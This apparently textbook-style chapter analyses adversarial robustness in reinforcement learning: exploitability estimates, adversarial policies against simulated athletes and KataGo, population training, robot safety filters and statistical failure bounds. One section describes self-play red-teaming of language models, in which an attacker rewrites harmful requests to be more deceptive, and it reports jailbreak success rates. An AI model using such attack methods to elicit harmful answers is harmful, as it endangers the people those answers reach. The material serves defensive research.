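In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) give an example of an adversary that can't produce a realistic disturbance. A robot learns to walk east while the adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. A deterministic adversary always blows from the same side in a given state, so the robot learns to push back against that wind and may become unstable when it stops. No single deterministic network can represent a strong, steady wind that might come from either side. An adversary that acts by altering the robot's motor commands also can't imitate a large change in mass or friction.

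As for poor equilibria, the two in the earlier game $0.1(x-1)^2+\cos x-\tfrac12(y-x)^2$ have worst-case costs of 0.42 and −0.62.

### How to estimate exploitability

The *exploitability* of a policy is how much worse it does against the best possible adversary than against the one it trained with:

$$E(\theta,\psi)=\max_{\psi'}f(\theta,\psi')-f(\theta,\psi).$$

At the local equilibrium of the first game, exploitability is $1.65-0.39=1.26$. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the value of the game instead of the training cost. The two definitions agree at a global Nash equilibrium, but the difference matters at a poor equilibrium. In the last example, the worse agent faces the most damaging attack during training, so its exploitability is zero by the first definition, although its worst-case cost is 1.04 above the lowest possible.

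Nobody can compute the maximum for a neural adversary, so researchers estimate it as follows:

1. Freeze the agent's weights.
2. Train a new adversary against the frozen agent, starting from random weights or from an adversary that beat a similar agent.
3. Repeat with other random seeds and settings, and keep the most damaging adversary.
4. Measure the agent's cost against that adversary in fresh runs. Picking the best of many noisy results would otherwise exaggerate the damage.

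With the agent frozen, the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the two players' updates can't cycle. But the adversary's training can still stop at a weak attack. If it finds $\hat\psi$, the estimate $f(\theta,\hat\psi)$ is, apart from sampling error, a *lower bound* on the true maximum. A large estimate proves that the agent is vulnerable, but a small one may only mean that training missed a stronger attack.

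In the first game, with the agent frozen at $x=-1$, half of the adversary's possible starting points lead uphill to the stronger attack. One new adversary therefore misses it half the time, and five independent ones all miss it about 3 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent of starting points led there, 100 new adversaries would all miss it 37 per cent of the time. For a neural adversary, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to the stronger attack.

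### Simulated sports

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that play two-player sports in a simulator. Another group had trained the agents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps by *self-play*, in which each agent practises against old versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze each agent and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the adversary only at the end of each game, based on whether it won or lost.

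In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47 per cent of games. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent, although it only lay on the ground in a contorted position while the runner fell over without being touched. To test whether this position was confusing the runner, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of it with a constant value. The runner then won 99 per cent of games against the adversarial blocker, but lost 78 per cent against the normal one.

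The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a player loses by falling over. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one humanoid opponent fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two humanoids, the adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than normal opponents did. It did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that agents are harder to attack when the adversary controls fewer of the numbers they observe (15 for the four-legged robots and 24 for the humanoids). But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which could also explain the difference.

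Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner.

These results prove that the runner and its original opponent weren't at a global Nash equilibrium. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to defeat agents at local Nash equilibria too, because the new adversary starts from random weights that probably lie outside the old adversary's basin of attraction. That is plausible, but they didn't check whether any of their victims was at a local equilibrium, so the experiment shows only that an agent can still be easy to beat after long self-play.

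### Superhuman Go programs

The simulated athletes were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might simply have reflected a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The researchers trained adversaries with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. These adversaries lose to human amateurs, but they won over 99 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead and over 97 per cent when it searched enough to be superhuman.

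In the most reliable attack, called *cyclic*, the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the whole ring. Amateurs can easily learn to defend against this, so it looked like a weakness that more training could remove.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already added hand-made examples of the attack to its training. The researchers also ran nine rounds of adversarial training, and built a Go program with a vision transformer in case the weakness came from the usual kind of network. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. Searching more steps per move makes a program stronger.

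| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples (December 2023 version) | induces the program to give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-made examples (May 2024 version) | larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | elongated ring | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
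| Vision transformer | ring on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

The nine-round defence closely resembles the 2017 loop of Pinto and colleagues. In each round, the program trained until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off, and then the adversary trained against the improved program. With moderate search, the program usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. But the adversary that won 81 per cent of games had never played against the program's earlier versions, and it was trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's computation. An engineer who saw only the program's results against the earlier adversaries would probably have called it robust.

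The defence did make attacks harder. The same adversary won only 4 per cent of games when the program used 4,096 search steps per move. Across the nine rounds, attacking also took 18 times as much computation as defending, so Tseng and colleagues think finding attacks with less computation would let a program train against many more of them.

Their experiment also shows that a lower bound on exploitability can be very misleading. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against the programs they were trained to beat. But the final adversary beat those programs too, which suggests that the earlier adversaries had got stuck at weak attacks. An estimate based on those earlier adversaries alone would have made three vulnerable programs look fairly safe.

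The transformer was also vulnerable, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the vulnerability. An agent whose only opponent plays exactly as it does has little reason to explore unusual positions and may get stuck in a local equilibrium. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

### Training against a population

If a single adversary settles on one attack, training with several might expose the agent to more attacks. Vinitsky and colleagues trained an agent alongside three or five adversaries, each starting from different random weights. They picked one at random for each simulated run and updated only the adversaries that had been picked. An adversary could change each motor command by up to a quarter of the agent's maximum.

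The first test for overfitting was to swap adversaries between training runs with different seeds. Agents trained against one adversary did well against their own and very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three adversaries did about equally well against their own and those from other runs. This comparison somewhat favors the three-adversary agents, because each of their scores is an average over three opponents and can hide a bad result against one of them. The test is also easier than one with newly trained attackers, because the swapped adversaries hadn't trained against the agent they faced.

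A second test changed the friction of different parts of the robot's body, which the adversaries could not do. The table shows the average return over ten seeds, where higher is better.

| Task | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

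Training against populations of adversaries helped a lot on the hopper, somewhat on the half-cheetah and hardly at all on the ant. Domain randomisation, which varied mass and friction during training, did best on two tasks but failed on the half-cheetah, where the agent learned to handle low friction but did worse in all other conditions. On the hopper, using more than three adversaries didn't improve results further. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that each adversary got too little practice because the total amount of simulation stayed the same.

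Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why populations help. The game $0.2xy-\cos y$ shows one way populations can help and one way they can fail. If two adversaries use opposite attacks, they pull the agent equally in both directions, and it settles at $x=0$, which has the lowest possible worst-case cost, 1. With three adversaries, at least two must use the same attack. The agent then gives that attack more weight and moves to one of its limits. Its average cost over the three adversaries falls from 1 to 0.81, but its worst-case cost rises to 1.65. Training against the most damaging adversary in the population, instead of a random one, would avoid this. Vinitsky and colleagues mention training against only the strongest adversaries as a possible extension.

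### Exploitability in recent robot work

By 2026, some robotics research explicitly targeted exploitability. Wu, Yang and colleagues trained four-legged robots for a touchdown game, in which each robot tries to reach a line at the opponent's end. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safety filter with MAGICS, then trained the playing policies with the filter on.

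Their theorem concerns a *perfect* filter, which blocks every unsafe action and allows every safe one. With such filters, a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game if both players must play safely. If a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy, it could gain from the same switch in the filtered game, because the filter wouldn't interfere.

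MAGICS doesn't supply a perfect safety filter. Wu, Yang and colleagues cite its convergence to a local minimax solution, but such a solution may be far from the true safe set. In their simulations, 10 per cent of games involved a safety violation. Their method still won 76.5 per cent of games on average. Adding the same filter to rival policies after training made them safer but not much better at winning.

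They estimated exploitability as the strongest opponent's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of games. The result was 0.11 for their method and between 0.54 and 0.75 for eight competing methods. As in the MAGICS tournament of Wang and colleagues, the opponents all came from the study's own training runs. None had trained against the frozen agent, so the true figure could be much higher than 0.11.

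Another method deliberately limits the adversary. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains a safety filter against a learned disturbance inside a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. The method stops any simulated run that leaves the region covered by the training data. This keeps the filter from learning from unreliable predictions, but it also keeps the adversary from exposing failures outside that region.

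### A safety theorem for language models

Attackers can also write prompts that get a language model to give harmful answers. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make it more deceptive, the defender answers the rewritten request, and a second model judges the answer. The paper proves that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

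The defender's loss is 1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal, and less than 0 for a safe and helpful answer. Suppose the players are at a Nash equilibrium but some prompt still gets an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time and cause a loss of 1. At an equilibrium it can't gain by switching, so the loss must already be 1. But then the defender could cut its loss to 0 or less by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

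In this argument, the attacker can switch to any prompt and the defender can stop answering altogether. At a local equilibrium, a small change in a player's weights may not help it, even if one of these large changes would. The proof therefore doesn't apply to local equilibria.

It also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. With random answers, a Nash equilibrium only ensures that the *average* cost of each prompt is at most 0. If a prompt gets an unsafe answer with probability $p$ and otherwise a safe one with cost $-s$, this means

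$$p-(1-p)s\le0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le\frac{s}{1+s}.$$

When $s$ is 1, its highest value, the defender could answer a prompt unsafely half the time at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the attacker always sends a request for which refusal is the best reply, and the defender refuses, so the cost is 0. The defender might answer some other prompt perfectly half the time and harmfully the other half. That prompt's average cost is also 0, so the attacker has no reason to switch to it, and the players are at an equilibrium.

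The training also uses extra rewards, such as one for following the required format, so the game is no longer strictly zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as limits on each player's policies and say the theorem still holds. But one limit forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the defender that refuses everything. The proof would then need another permitted policy that is always safe.

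Liu and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't guarantee that training converges to a Nash equilibrium, and their test results show that it didn't. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 74 per cent of the deceptive prompts in one benchmark before self-play and 37 per cent afterwards. At a Nash equilibrium, the figure would have been zero. Random sampling can't explain the gap, because the model gave its most likely answer to each prompt in this test. An attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66 per cent of the time, down from 76.

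Self-play was still useful. A version of the model that trained only as the defender, on a fixed set of attacks, gave harmful answers to 50 per cent of the same deceptive prompts. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker against several defender models at once and also reports that self-play improves the defenders' robustness on held-out tests. These experimental results are good reasons to use self-play, but they don't depend on an equilibrium.

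### Checking the policy that training produced

Some assurances don't require training to converge, because they test the finished policy directly. The gameplay filter of Nguyen and colleagues does this while the robot is running. Before each action, the filter simulates the robot taking that action and then switching to its safety policy while the learned adversary attacks. If the simulated robot avoids failure for the whole look-ahead period, the real robot may take the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

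This check can be useful even if the networks aren't at an equilibrium, but it depends on the simulator, the length of the look-ahead and the adversary. Suppose a robot fails if its lean exceeds 2.5, and it proposes to increase its lean from 1 to 1.8. A push of 1 to the right would take it to 2.8, so the filter should reject the action. If the learned adversary always pushes left, the simulated lean is only 0.8 and the filter accepts the action. The learned adversary in the ISAACS car experiment also missed some of the agent's weaknesses.

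An engineer can also test a learned safe set statistically before the robot is used. Draw $n$ starting states at random from the set, run the safety policy from each, and count the failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To have 99.9 per cent confidence in a bound, set this chance to 0.001:

$$(1-p)^n=0.001,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.001^{1/n}\approx\frac{6.9}{n}.$$

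With 10,000 trials and no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.07 per cent. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.09 per cent. The calculation does not depend on the number of weights in the network or how it was trained.

Small trials give much weaker bounds. In the touchdown experiments, the real robot defended against a human and avoided safety violations in nine of ten rounds. If the rounds are treated as independent, this result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 39 per cent.

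If some trials fail, the engineer can shrink the safe set instead of discarding it. The critic gives each state a danger estimate, so the engineer can find the lowest estimate among the starting states of the failed trials and keep only states with estimates below it. Bad states, meaning those that would lead to failure, can then still make up more than a fraction $p$ of the original set only if none of the $n$ trials started from the bad states with the lowest estimates that together make up that fraction. This again has probability $(1-p)^n$. So after 10,000 trials, the remaining bad states make up at most 0.07 per cent of the original set, with 99.9 per cent confidence. If the smaller set contains only half of the original states, they make up at most 0.14 per cent of it.

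These bounds apply only to the conditions the trials sampled. The trials must also be independent, so 10,000 moments from one long walk don't count as 10,000 trials. With a failure rate of 0.07 per cent, a robot that repeats the tested task 1,000 times a day could fail about five times a week. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 6.9 million trials without a failure.

A policy that rarely fails under random conditions can still fail very often under attack. In the runner-and-blocker game, Gleave and colleagues found that the runner lost less than 1 per cent of its games to blockers that moved at random or not at all, but 86 per cent to the trained adversary.
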